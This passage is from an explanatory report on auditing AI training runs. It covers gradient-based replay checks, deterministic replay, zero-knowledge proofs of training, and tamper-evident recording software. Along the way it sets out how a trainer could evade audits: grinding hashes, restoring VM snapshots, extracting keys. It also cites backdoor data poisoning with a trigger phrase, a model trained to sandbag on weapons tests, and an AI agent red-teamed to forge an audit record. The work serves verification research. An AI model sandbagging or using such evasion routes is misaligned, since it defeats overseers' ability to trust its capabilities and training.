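5. The committee accepts the work only if a majority of members find that every selected stretch passes.

The audit seed is

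```
audit seed = H("audit", root of final model, root of checkpoints, later value)
```

where the later value can be a block hash or the output of a beacon. The later value keeps the provider from grinding. Including the roots gives every job its own sample, even if several jobs use the same beacon value. The seed has no effect on the training, because the task has already fixed every batch and every random number.

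The committee also checks that the first checkpoint matches the published initial model, that the last one matches the delivered model, and that the provider hasn't changed any parameters it was supposed to leave alone.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

At the end of a stretch in OVIG, each committee member has two sets of parameters, one from the replay and one that the provider committed to. The member computes the gradient at both, using the same batch of examples, and compares the two gradients parameter by parameter instead of measuring the distance between the two sets of parameters.

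Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is 50a² + b²/2, so its gradient is (100a, b). If the two endpoints are 0.01 apart, their gradients differ by 1 when the difference is in a, but by only 0.01 when it is in b. The difference in a also has far more effect on the error. Comparing gradients is therefore a weak test for changes like the one in b, and Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that are visible in the gradient.

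The member sorts the differences by size and compares them with the limits at 23 points in that ranking, including the median and the maximum. A second set of limits applies to the differences relative to the size of the gradient. A single overall distance could hide a large change in a few parameters.

To set the limits, someone first runs a short piece of honest training and replays it on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The limits are derived from the largest difference between honest results for each parameter, and the deployed version multiplies them by three. Rounding differences are usually largest early in training, so limits set on the first steps tend to be loose later.

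### What OVIG caught and what it cost

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 stretches by dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with less precision than declared, or altering the inputs. The check rejected all the tampered stretches and none of the honest ones.

They also tested an attacker who knows the limits and changes the training as much as those limits allow, to make the model give chosen wrong answers. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, but under OVIG's limits it changed none. Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the attack. In a separate test on the image classifier ResNet-152, all ten targeted answers changed while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

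A test based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, did much worse as the stretches grew longer. The table shows how often the same kind of attack succeeded.

| Model | Weight distance, 1 step | Weight distance, 100 steps | Weight distance, 2,000 steps | OVIG, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 2% | 5% | 11% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

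These results assume that the committee opens the stretch in question. If it opens 25 of the 500 stretches, a provider that cheats in only one stretch escapes 95 percent of the time, while a provider that cheats in 50 escapes about 7 percent of the time. The provider also puts down a deposit, which it can lose if it fails the audit.

Honest providers can also fail the check. In the main test, Su and colleagues set the limits on the first 100 steps, without tripling them, and replayed the next 3,000 honest steps. In the worst case, the check rejected 13 of them, or 0.433 percent. The tripled limits worked well in most tests on new settings, but when limits set on mathematics problems were reused on a dataset of general instructions, the check rejected 1.1 percent of honest steps.

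A single rejected stretch fails the audit, so even a 1.1 percent chance of rejecting an honest stretch is high. If each of 25 stretches had that chance, independently of the others, an honest provider would fail 24 percent of the time. Su and colleagues assume a failure rate of 0.5 percent for the whole audit when they calculate deposits. An owner who wants to stay near that rate should set new limits for each dataset.

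They estimated the storage and computation needed for a run of a million steps with a committee of five. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step would reduce storage 1,996-fold, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Checking 5 percent of the stretches would then add 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the work of setting the limits, and checking 1 percent would add 3.1 percent.

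### From post-training to a frontier model

The storage figure is low partly because the provider in this estimate trained only 25 million of the model's roughly four billion parameters, and used a method with no optimiser state. Suppose a provider instead trained all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model with Adam, a common method that keeps two extra numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint would take up 12 terabytes, and 501 checkpoints would take up about 6,000 terabytes.

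The trainer could save space by committing and answering challenges as she goes. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), she publishes a Merkle root after each epoch, and the next block hash on a blockchain can select the stretches to check. She keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the rest. This reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on models with at most 500,000 parameters. But if the total number of checks is fixed and the early epochs use them up, she knows that nobody will check the later ones. Drawing a fresh sample from every epoch would avoid this.

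Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from summary statistics of the gradients, which need far less storage than checkpoints. Fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only replaying parts of the training exposed them.

OVIG also relies on an owner who writes the whole recipe before someone else carries it out. A frontier developer usually does both, so it could choose initial weights or a data order that suits it. Auditing it would require something like the seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset.

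Other limits would matter at any scale. A majority of the committee must be honest. The members need the training data to replay a stretch, and OVIG doesn't keep it private. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimiser state. In the one-parameter example, a trainer who reported the right w but a false z at a checkpoint would change the next step, and an auditor starting from that checkpoint would repeat the change. OVIG checks that the optimiser state at the end of each stretch is consistent with the replay, but the experiments didn't test whether an attacker could get around this check.

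### Replaying to the last bit

The auditor wouldn't need a tolerance if the replay gave exactly the same bits as the original run. The easiest way to match them is to use the same type and number of chips and fix the order of every sum. Many developers already do this because it makes faults easier to find. According to *DASH* (2026), training that gives identical results each time is increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

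The slowdown varies. Rhyner and colleagues cite 2 percent for the training library Megatron Core, while *DASH* finds that fixing the order can reduce the speed of attention, one of the main operations in a language model, by up to 37.9 percent. *DASH* proposes better scheduling to recover part of the lost speed.

An auditor with different chips needs another method. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer keep a log of rounding decisions. Suppose one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, and both have to round to a whole number. The trainer records that she rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down too, so both continue from 2. The log has to cover calculations throughout the model, even if the trainer adjusts only a few parameters. For the job they analyzed, Su and colleagues estimate that this method would add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and need 1,149 times as much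 storage.

Another way is to avoid rounding until the end of each sum. If the computer in the earlier example had room for four digits, it would get 1,008 whatever order it added the numbers in. CertiSum does this for training with 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that the chip's ordinary 24-digit binary arithmetic can add them exactly in 99.2 percent of cases. The software identifies results that are certain to be exact and recomputes the others with a slower method. Rhyner and colleagues used it to train an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on NVIDIA and AMD chips and got identical bits at every stage. In their larger tests, on AMD chips, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, but less time than in 16-bit training. They cite OPEN-1B, an earlier system for exact replay on different hardware, which took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as 16-bit training.

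Exact methods like CertiSum slow down every step of the run, whereas allowing a tolerance puts most of the extra work in the stretches the auditor checks. But exact methods leave a forger no margin to exploit, and rounding can't make an honest trainer fail. The auditor can hash his own result and compare it with the committed hash, so he doesn't need the checkpoint at the end of a stretch. Two honest auditors who replay the same stretch must reach the same verdict, so anyone with the data and suitable chips could settle a dispute without a committee vote.

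## Can a training audit be public while the model and data stay private?

In principle, a trainer can keep her model and data private by answering a public challenge with a zero-knowledge proof instead of opening her files. The proof would show, without revealing the weights or the examples, that a sampled training step followed the committed recipe. In a replay audit, by contrast, whoever re-runs part of the training needs the checkpoints and the training data. Three researchers published a detailed design for the zero-knowledge approach in June 2026, but nobody has built it yet.

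### Secrets that protect the trainer and secrets that protect the audit

A trainer hides her weights, data and architecture from competitors. She knows them herself, so the audit can't rely on their secrecy to stop her from cheating. If a thief publishes the weights, she loses something valuable, but the auditor's verdict is as reliable as before.

A sealed audit seed has the opposite purpose. The auditor hides it from the trainer, and if the trainer learns it early, the auditor's verdict is worthless.

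| Hidden value | Hidden from | For how long | What a leak does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, data, architecture | The auditor and the public | As long as they are valuable | The trainer loses trade secrets |
| Random strings added before hashing | The auditor and the public | As long as the data behind them | Outsiders can test guesses about the data |
| Sealed audit seed | The trainer | Until she has committed to the whole record | She cheats where nobody will look |
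| Hidden test questions | The trainer | As long as the test is in use | She trains the model on them |

A public challenge can replace the seed and sometimes the test questions. It doesn't help with the items in the first two rows, which require hiding commitments and a way to check a value without seeing it.

Schnorr's protocol already lets a prover show knowledge of one secret number, x, without revealing it. The verifier could have forged a record of the protocol without knowing x, so he can't learn anything about x from a real record. Cryptographers call a protocol *zero-knowledge* if, whatever the verifier does, someone without the secret could produce a record that the verifier can't tell from a real one. Zero-knowledge protocols can prove much longer statements, such as "I know weights and examples that match these published hashes and for which this training step is correct".

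### A record of hashes and network traffic

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe how to use such proofs for the first and longest phase of training a large language model. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The trainer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step, covering the architecture, the order of every sum, and the seed that determines the batches. She publishes a single hash that combines the hash of this specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights.
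2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. She runs one training step on them from the initial weights and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, her chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and she publishes the roots.
4. Devices called *network taps* hash the traffic on the cables between her machines.
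5. Each step's hashes go into a chain, in which every link includes the one before it. At the end the auditor signs the last link, which freezes the record.
6. The auditor opens his seed, which selects steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
7. The trainer re-runs the selected steps on her own machines and sends zero-knowledge proofs that the selected numbers are right.

The taps are needed because the trainer produces all the other hashes herself and could otherwise invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor installs the taps. In the weaker one, network cards in the trainer's machines do the hashing and attest to the software they run. This version can be deployed sooner but gives less protection against tampering with that software or the supply chain.

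Consider one number in one layer. A machine multiplies the inputs (2, 3) by the weights (4, −1) and gets 5. It then applies *ReLU*, a common rule that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone, and sends the result to the next machine. If the seed selects this number, the trainer gives the private values to a public checking program, which verifies that

```
(2, 3)                 is in the committed input
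(4, −1)                is in the committed weights
2·4 + 3·(−1) = 5       with the chip's own rounding
5                      is in the committed product
ReLU(5) = 5            is in the committed output
5                      is at the right place in the traffic the tap hashed
```

She runs this program inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly. She merges the proofs for all the layers into one proof of about 200 kilobytes and sends it to the auditor. He never sees the 2, the 3 or the weights, but he does learn the length of the run, the number of layers, the model's approximate size, and which positions the seed selected.

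The same proofs can enforce a limit that the trainer declared in advance. Each one can carry a running total of the computation used so far and fail if the total exceeds the limit. If she secretly trains on twice as much data as she committed to, half of her steps use examples that are missing from the dataset's Merkle tree, and opening the inputs of seven random steps exposes her 99 percent of the time. (Computing on machines without taps is a separate problem.)

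### Why the proofs check only samples

The checking program has to reproduce the chip's rounding, so it can't use a well-known shortcut for checking matrix products. The shortcut tests whether A times B equals C by comparing A·(B·r) with C·r for a random list of numbers r. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again, and with exact arithmetic a wrong C almost always fails. But with rounded arithmetic a correct C usually fails too, because the two sides add their terms in different orders.

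Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries of C, each of which has a known order of additions. By the sampling formula, 4,605 random entries miss a deviation that affects 1 percent of them with probability

```
0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20
```

That figure applies to a single matrix in a step the auditor has already chosen to open. The choice of steps is the weak point. If 1 percent of all steps are bad, an auditor who opens 1,000 random steps misses all the bad ones with probability 0.99^1000, or 4.3 × 10^−5, about one in 23,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, a sample of the same size misses it 99 percent of the time.

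Checking entries also gives less assurance than replaying the whole step bit for bit, because in a full replay one wrong entry would change the final hash. One matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, the model used for the cost estimates, has about 34 million entries. A trainer who altered 3,000 of them and used the altered values from then on would pass the 4,605 checks about two thirds of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm guarantee for deviations below 1 percent.

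Proving a full training step of this model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They propose a cheaper mixture for a run of 100,000 steps on a $100 million budget:

| Kind of check | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in one step | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| One whole step | 10 | $140,000 |

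That adds up to $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the budget, but it isn't enough to reach the one-in-23,000 figure. If 1 percent of steps are bad, checking ten whole steps misses all the bad ones 90 percent of the time. The 10,000 small checks cover many more steps, but each one detects a bad step only if it also tests the operation that went wrong. Proving 1,000 whole steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 percent of the budget.

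The audit also adds overhead for the trainer, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at 2 to 10 percent of the training budget. Most of that comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed a seven-billion-parameter model running on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in their tests. The overhead from hashing is projected, not measured, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement at any scale.

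Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The estimate depends on solving several open problems, such as working out which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the model. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their parameters for each word. They note that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models are becoming more important at the frontier.

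### How long the seed stays hidden

In the main version, the auditor draws the seed before training starts and publishes a hiding commitment to it. The seed must then stay secret for the whole run, which can last months. Someone at the auditor's office could sell it to the trainer, who would then know which 1,000 of her 100,000 steps the auditor will open. The security analysis accounts for the chance that she breaks the commitment, but it can't account for the chance that someone sells her the seed.

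A second version divides the run into windows, mainly to save storage. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Keeping only the last 100 takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for such a cluster, but then the trainer has to prove the sampled steps before she deletes them. Each window works like this:

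1. Before it starts, the auditor either commits to a new seed or names the beacon value that he will use.
2. When it ends, a signed or timestamped certificate freezes the record.
3. The seed or the beacon value then selects the steps.
4. The trainer delivers the proofs by a deadline. A missing proof counts as a failure, and nobody draws a second sample.

A beacon leaves no seed to steal during the run. Spreading the 1,000 checks evenly over windows of equal length also gives a trainer who spoils 1 percent of the steps no better chance of escaping detection than a single unsplit sample would, wherever she puts them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the main version, and that the windowed version needs its own analysis, including rules about timing.

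Nothing obvious prevents the main version from using a beacon too. The auditor could name a beacon round scheduled for after he signs the last link, which would bind him as firmly as a sealed seed. Choosing the sample from a hash of the record would be insecure, because the trainer would need only about 23,000 tries to find a record whose sample misses her bad steps.

### The key inside the tap

The taps also need a secret key, which a beacon can't replace. Without it, an auditor could test guesses about the traffic against the published hashes, as he could with a guessable page of the ledger. In the security analysis, the tap therefore mixes this key into each hash. The trainer and the tap may know the key, but the auditor must not, even if he installed the tap.

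So far the key protects only the trainer's privacy. But if she knows the key and can add values to the record without going through the tap, she can fake traffic that never crossed a cable. The audit then depends on her being unable to add values this way, and the analysis assumes that she and the tap don't collude. The tap could sign its hashes with a second key unknown to her, but somebody would have to keep that key secret for as long as the tap was in use.

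### Whether anyone has proved a training step this way

The riskiest part of the plan is proving *backpropagation*, the calculation that works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) had already presented a zero-knowledge proof of training that includes backpropagation through ReLU and scales to networks with a million parameters or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that nobody has demonstrated this, and elsewhere in their paper they credit *zkDL* with tens of millions of parameters. The University of Waterloo's project page for *zkDL*, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives a proving time of one minute per update for a network of ten million parameters. Another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per update for a network of similar size, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

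Their narrower claim fits the evidence better: nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. *zkDL* uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale, so its proofs describe a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. According to a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the provers they measured all convert models to whole or fixed-point numbers first. VeriLoRA, one of the systems reviewed, proves fine-tuning steps for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes each, about a thousand times as long as the steps take to run. But it handles a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.

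Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. At one minute per step, proving every step of a million-step training run would take almost two years for the ten-million-parameter network, while proving 1,000 sampled steps would take 17 hours. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if floating-point backpropagation poses a fundamental obstacle.

### Taking the files into a guarded room

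Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes a different plan for the same problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026. The plan is meant for an agreement between rival states that trust neither each other's inspectors nor each other's chips. Taps again send only hashes to the auditor, and the trainer keeps the original data. The auditor can later challenge any part of the record, and the trainer must then bring that part into a sealed room inside her own data centre.

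The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The trainer, the auditor, and a third party each trust a different one. Each cluster receives the same files, checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation, and applies the agreed rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters' results all match, and by default it reveals little more than which hashes passed. Challenges enter through a one-way optical link. Before a result goes out, the trainer's equipment converts it from light to electricity and back, to remove any message hidden in the signal or its timing. Glass fibre splitters give both sides a copy, so each can check what the other's equipment sent.

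The checks in this room run on ordinary chips and avoid most of the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. The auditor can also re-examine the record years later with better software, so a cheater has to evade detection by programs that don't exist yet. For questions of judgement, such as whether a batch of text is forbidden training material, that flexibility matters more than cryptographic certainty.

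The trainer, however, has to let a computer she doesn't trust read her weights. That computer could leak one bit of the weights by giving a wrong result whenever that bit is 1. The three clusters would then disagree, and no result would come out. The house buyer in the garbled-circuit protocol leaked information in the same way when he stopped. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate before investigating.

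The auditor can draw the challenge publicly because the taps sent him the hashes long before. The audit's soundness still depends on keeping one secret inside the room, the claimed result of the computation. Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which may themselves be compromised, and a chip that had the claimed result could return it without computing anything. Each side therefore has a small trusted computer that gives the chips the inputs but not the result. The result needs to stay secret only until the chips have answered.

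Cankaya's draft deals mainly with models in use, where the taps are on the link that carries requests and answers. Monitoring training would need a sealed perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster internal cables. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical, and calculates that they might already be practical for checking a sample of a model's answers. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. A day without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of the answers broke the rules.

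### Proving a result instead of a process

Even a perfect proof that the trainer followed her recipe may not rule out what the auditor is worried about. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model while running every step correctly. They propose proving instead that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data.

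The one-parameter model from the replay example shows why this can work. With the single example x = 2, y = 6, its error is (2w − 6)², which is lowest at w = 3, and the slope of the error is 8·(w − 3). If the trainer delivers w = 2.9, one calculation gives a slope of −0.8, so w is 0.1 away from the best value, however she arrived at it. Likewise, the size of the statement that Tan and colleagues prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But their method needs a *convex* problem, where the error has a single valley, as it does here. The error of a large neural network doesn't have that shape, so nobody knows where the network's best possible weights are.

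Liang and colleagues ask for less. Their protocol proves how well a committed language model predicts text that the auditor chooses afterwards:

1. The auditor fixes the measure and the range of results he will accept.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks passages of text and sends them to her.
4. She runs the model on them and proves the result in zero knowledge.

The usual measure is the *loss*, which depends on the probability that the model gave each word that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent adds 0.69 to the loss and one of 25 percent adds 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's average loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could use a gap of that size to check a company's claim that it had adapted its model to medicine.

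The weights stay private, though the architecture is public. A fresh random number for each row of weights keeps the commitment hiding.

For a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added the results, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. At these speeds, proving a hundred passages with the largest model would take one GPU more than three and a half hours.

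A good loss reveals little about how the trainer achieved it. A model trained on stolen books may predict new text very well. Liang and colleagues say that such a certificate doesn't establish a model's safety or provenance. The certificate also applies to a rounded copy of the weights, so a separate check has to link that copy to the model that customers use.

### Test questions drawn after the commitment

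Companies and evaluators often keep test questions hidden so that nobody can train a model on them. If the auditor drew the questions after the trainer had committed to the weights, this secrecy would be unnecessary, at least for tests with a plentiful supply of new questions. The auditor could then publish the questions, and anyone could check that they were fair.

The test questions have to come from a supply too large to memorise, such as arithmetic problems generated from a beacon value, or from material that didn't exist at the time of the commitment, such as the following week's news. Drawing at random from a fixed public list isn't enough. Suppose the list has 10,000 questions and the model can really answer half of them. If the trainer makes it memorise the answers to 2,000 questions, half of which it could already answer, a random sample will put its score at about 60 percent. That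 score is accurate for the list but overstates how well the model answers other questions.

The rule for choosing the passages should also be public. Liang and colleagues let the auditor pick them, so the auditor can choose ones they know will suit or embarrass the trainer. Selecting the passages with a published rule and a beacon value would remove that choice.

Hidden questions still have an advantage when each one takes a long time to write. If experts need a day to write a good chemistry problem, an evaluator will want to use it on many models, but once it is published after one audit, developers can train the next model on it. The loss measures how well a model predicts a given text, but many tests require the model to write an answer, and long answers are slow to prove. Xia and colleagues report that a leading system proves 86 to 174 tokens of generated text a minute on a single machine,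 for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 12 to 23 minutes.

New questions also don't help against a trainer who wants a low score. Suppose a regulator tests whether models can help with weapons, and she trains hers to hide its ability whenever a question looks like part of that test. She knows what kind of question to expect because the auditor fixed the measure before she committed, and the model will fail new questions of that kind as reliably as old ones. To catch her, the auditor would have to make the test look like ordinary use and keep its form secret, though the questions themselves need not be secret.

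## What happens when the trainer's own machine issues the challenge?

If the trainer's own machine decides which updates to replay, the audit depends on secrets again, because the trainer must not be able to test, before committing to an update, whether it would be replayed. The advantage is that the machine can replay an update while everything it needs is still in memory, so nobody has to store checkpoints or wait for an outside auditor. Liu and Sharma (2026) describe such a system in *Training Witnesses*. Their goal is to let researchers show which data they trained a model on without anyone having to repeat the run.

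### One record for every update

The trainer adds Liu and Sharma's recording software to her training code. For each update, the software does the following:

1. Before the update, it records a short sketch of the parameters, a hash of the optimiser state, and a hash of the batch of data that the trainer declares.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimiser hash.
3. It hashes all these values together with the previous record and a number used only for this run. The result gives a number between 0 and 1.
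4. If that number is 0.01 or less, the software repeats the declared update from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the one before.

A website acts as the auditor and receives the records during the run. It checks the signatures, the links, and that each update starts where the last one ended. It doesn't repeat any training. The software also commits to the compiled program for one update and measures its size, because a trainer could hide a training set inside the program instead of declaring the data.

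The sketch consists of weighted sums of the parameters, with fixed random multipliers. Suppose a row of the model has two parameters, 5 and 10, and the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 3 + 8 = 11. Changing only one parameter always changes the sum, but changing both can leave it the same. For example, 9 and 7 give 5.4 + 5.6, which is also 11. With more sums per row, a trainer has to change more parameters to keep them all the same. An auditor who has the finished model can recompute the sketch to check that the model belongs to the record.

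Each record also contains a hash of every fixed-length passage in the batch. The hashes are there so that someone who wrote a test question can find out whether the trainer declared it as training data, but they also let outsiders test guesses about data the trainer wanted to keep private.

### What it cost and what it caught

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model of 2.02 billion parameters split over two GPUs, the run with recording took at most 1.19 times as long as the reference run and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Split runs suit the method because the software can copy the optimiser state while the GPUs exchange data.

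To test detection, they substituted, added or removed training sequences without declaring it, while the software checked 1 percent of updates. The detection rates matched the theoretical ones almost exactly. An earlier system that copies out the whole state at every update and replays a sample was much slower. The statistical test by Choi and colleagues, which looks for signs that a model has just seen the declared examples, couldn't reliably detect added data. But the comparison left out the other half of their method, which is to retrain segments of the run. When Choi and colleagues added about 3 percent extra data to one segment of a run with a 70-million-parameter model, retraining that segment revealed the addition.

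Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of data that would meaningfully poison a model. They take their benchmark from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues made models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This took 250 poisoned documents regardless of model size, while 100 weren't enough. If the 250 documents fall in 250 different updates, the software misses all of them 8 percent of the time. If the trainer packs ten into each batch, she alters only 25 updates and escapes detection 78 percent of the time.

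Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when these were packed more densely into each poisoned batch, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of updates to learn the trigger. But they saw this only with many poisoned examples per batch, and ten documents are a small share of a large batch. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run, which is the easiest case to detect.

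### The values the trainer must not know

Suppose the software used an ordinary public hash in step 3. The trainer could train on a forbidden batch, declare a harmless one, and compute for herself whether the hash selects the update. Ninety-nine times out of 100, it doesn't. If it does, she can swap two documents in the declared batch and hash again. Grinding is rarely this easy. She needs 1.01 tries on average, and she doesn't have to repeat the training step because she never trained on the declared batch.

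Liu and Sharma therefore have the software mix a secret into each hash and change it after every use, so that she can't ask for a second decision. The software also holds several other values:

- A fresh key signs each record, and the software derives the next key from it by hashing. A long-lived root key vouches for the first one.
- The hash of the optimiser state is a fast one that uses random multipliers. Someone who knew them beforehand could build two different states with the same hash, so they stay hidden until the states are fixed.
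- The single-use number identifies the run. The auditor registers one attempt for each number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

The single-use number doesn't have to be secret, but someone other than the trainer has to count the attempts. In the working system, software on the trainer's machine generates the number.

The trainer controls the computer that holds all of these secrets, so Liu and Sharma protect them with *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program to hide its keys from whoever runs it. This technique has a poor record. In the WhibOx (2024) contest, developers submitted 47 programs that each contained a secret signing key. Attackers extracted every key, and the strongest program lasted almost five days. The top attacking team broke 46 of the programs. Contestants had to publish their source code, whereas the recording software is a compiled program that also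 checks its surroundings, so it may be harder to attack, but a dishonest trainer would have months to try.

Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a valid record that concealed some training data. It failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma don't claim that the protection is exhaustively secure, and say they did not do a full professional audit. One agent's failure in eight hours is weak evidence against the contest results.

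The trainer might be able to cheat without extracting the software's secrets. If she runs the software inside a virtual machine, she could save a copy of the whole machine, including the secrets, before an update and then see whether the software selects that update. If it does, she could restore the copy, change the declared batch and try again. The restored software would have no record of the first attempt. Sending every record to the website doesn't prevent this if she can hold back a record until she has seen the decision. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the software's behaviour or copy its code, but their experiments don't test this attack.

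### What a zero-knowledge virtual machine would replace

The stricter version runs the trusted part of the software in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and Liu and Sharma's formal proofs rely on this version. The auditor doesn't have to trust a hidden signing key, because each proof from the virtual machine shows that the published program ran correctly.

Such a machine doesn't hide anything from the person who runs it. RISC Zero, which makes one, says its privacy goal is to keep details of the execution out of the proof. HackenProof, which hosts a bug bounty for RISC Zero's machine, notes in the rules that the prover has full knowledge of the system. A trainer who ran the recording program this way could therefore read the secret in step 3. She couldn't forge the result of a replay, but she could try declared batches until one wasn't selected, then truthfully prove that the program had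 made that decision.

| Hidden value or rule | What it prevents | With a zero-knowledge virtual machine | With a later beacon value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Invented records and replay results | Not needed | Still needed if her own software reports the replays |
| Secret in the decision hash | Trying batches until one escapes | Still needed | Not needed |
| Multipliers in the optimiser hash | Two states with the same hash | Still needed, unless an ordinary hash replaces it | The same |
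| One attempt per run | Restarting after a bad draw | Still needed | Still needed |

Liu and Sharma give no timings for the stricter version. It would require proving calculations on billions of numbers at every update, so its overhead would probably be far higher than the 19 percent of the version they tested.

### Does evasion take 100 training runs?

Even if every secret holds, a trainer might repeat the whole run until the software happens to miss all her altered updates. Liu and Sharma argue that this is impractical because, at a check rate of 0.01, she would need 1/0.01 = 100 full runs on average. But 1/0.01 is the average number of updates until the software checks one. The number of runs depends on *k*, the number of updates she alters:

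```
chance that one run escapes   = 0.99^k
runs needed on average        = 1 / 0.99^k
```

The last column of the table shows what happens if she can retry single updates, for example by restoring a copy of the machine.

| Altered updates | Chance that all escape | Full runs needed on average | Extra tries if she can retry single updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 1 |
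| 250 | 8% | 12 | 2.5 |
| 458 | 1% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 10 |

The estimate of 100 runs is right only for about 458 altered updates. It is far too low for 1,000 altered updates, where the system is safer than Liu and Sharma say, and too high for a single one, which the trainer will probably hide on her first run. The rule of one registered attempt matters most between these extremes. For example, a developer who can afford three small training runs could hide 100 altered updates if nobody counted the runs she abandoned.

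These figures assume that a replay always exposes an altered update, which the proof doesn't guarantee in every case. The software compares the optimiser state in full, so a replay will catch any undeclared data that changed it. For the parameters, the software compares only the sketch and one randomly chosen value. Suppose the sketch has 99 sums per row and the trainer changes 100 parameters out of 2 billion in a way that leaves the sketch and the optimiser state unchanged. A replay would have a one in 20 million chance of finding the change. Since the software replays only one update in 100, the guaranteed chance of detection is one in 2 billion.

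It isn't clear that such a small change could do any harm. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model so that it behaved differently on chosen text but kept the same sketch. The sketch exposed every altered model they report. Trying to match the sketch also made it hard to change the chosen answers without disturbing the model's behaviour on ordinary training text.

### If the secret gets out

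A trainer who learns only the secret in the decision hash can alter every update. In a run of 100,000 updates, she would need about 1,000 extra hashes, which take less than a second. Checking more updates would help a little. At a 50 percent check rate, she would need two tries per update instead of 1.01, which is still trivial.

A trainer who has the signing keys doesn't need to keep false updates from being selected for replay. The replay runs on her machine, and the auditor learns the result only from a signed record, so she can sign a record of a match even if the replay didn't match. Even replaying every update wouldn't catch her. Each key determines the next, so one stolen key is enough for the rest of the run, and the root key would let her start as many false runs as she liked. The auditor might never find out, because the records would look normal.

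### Waiting for a beacon

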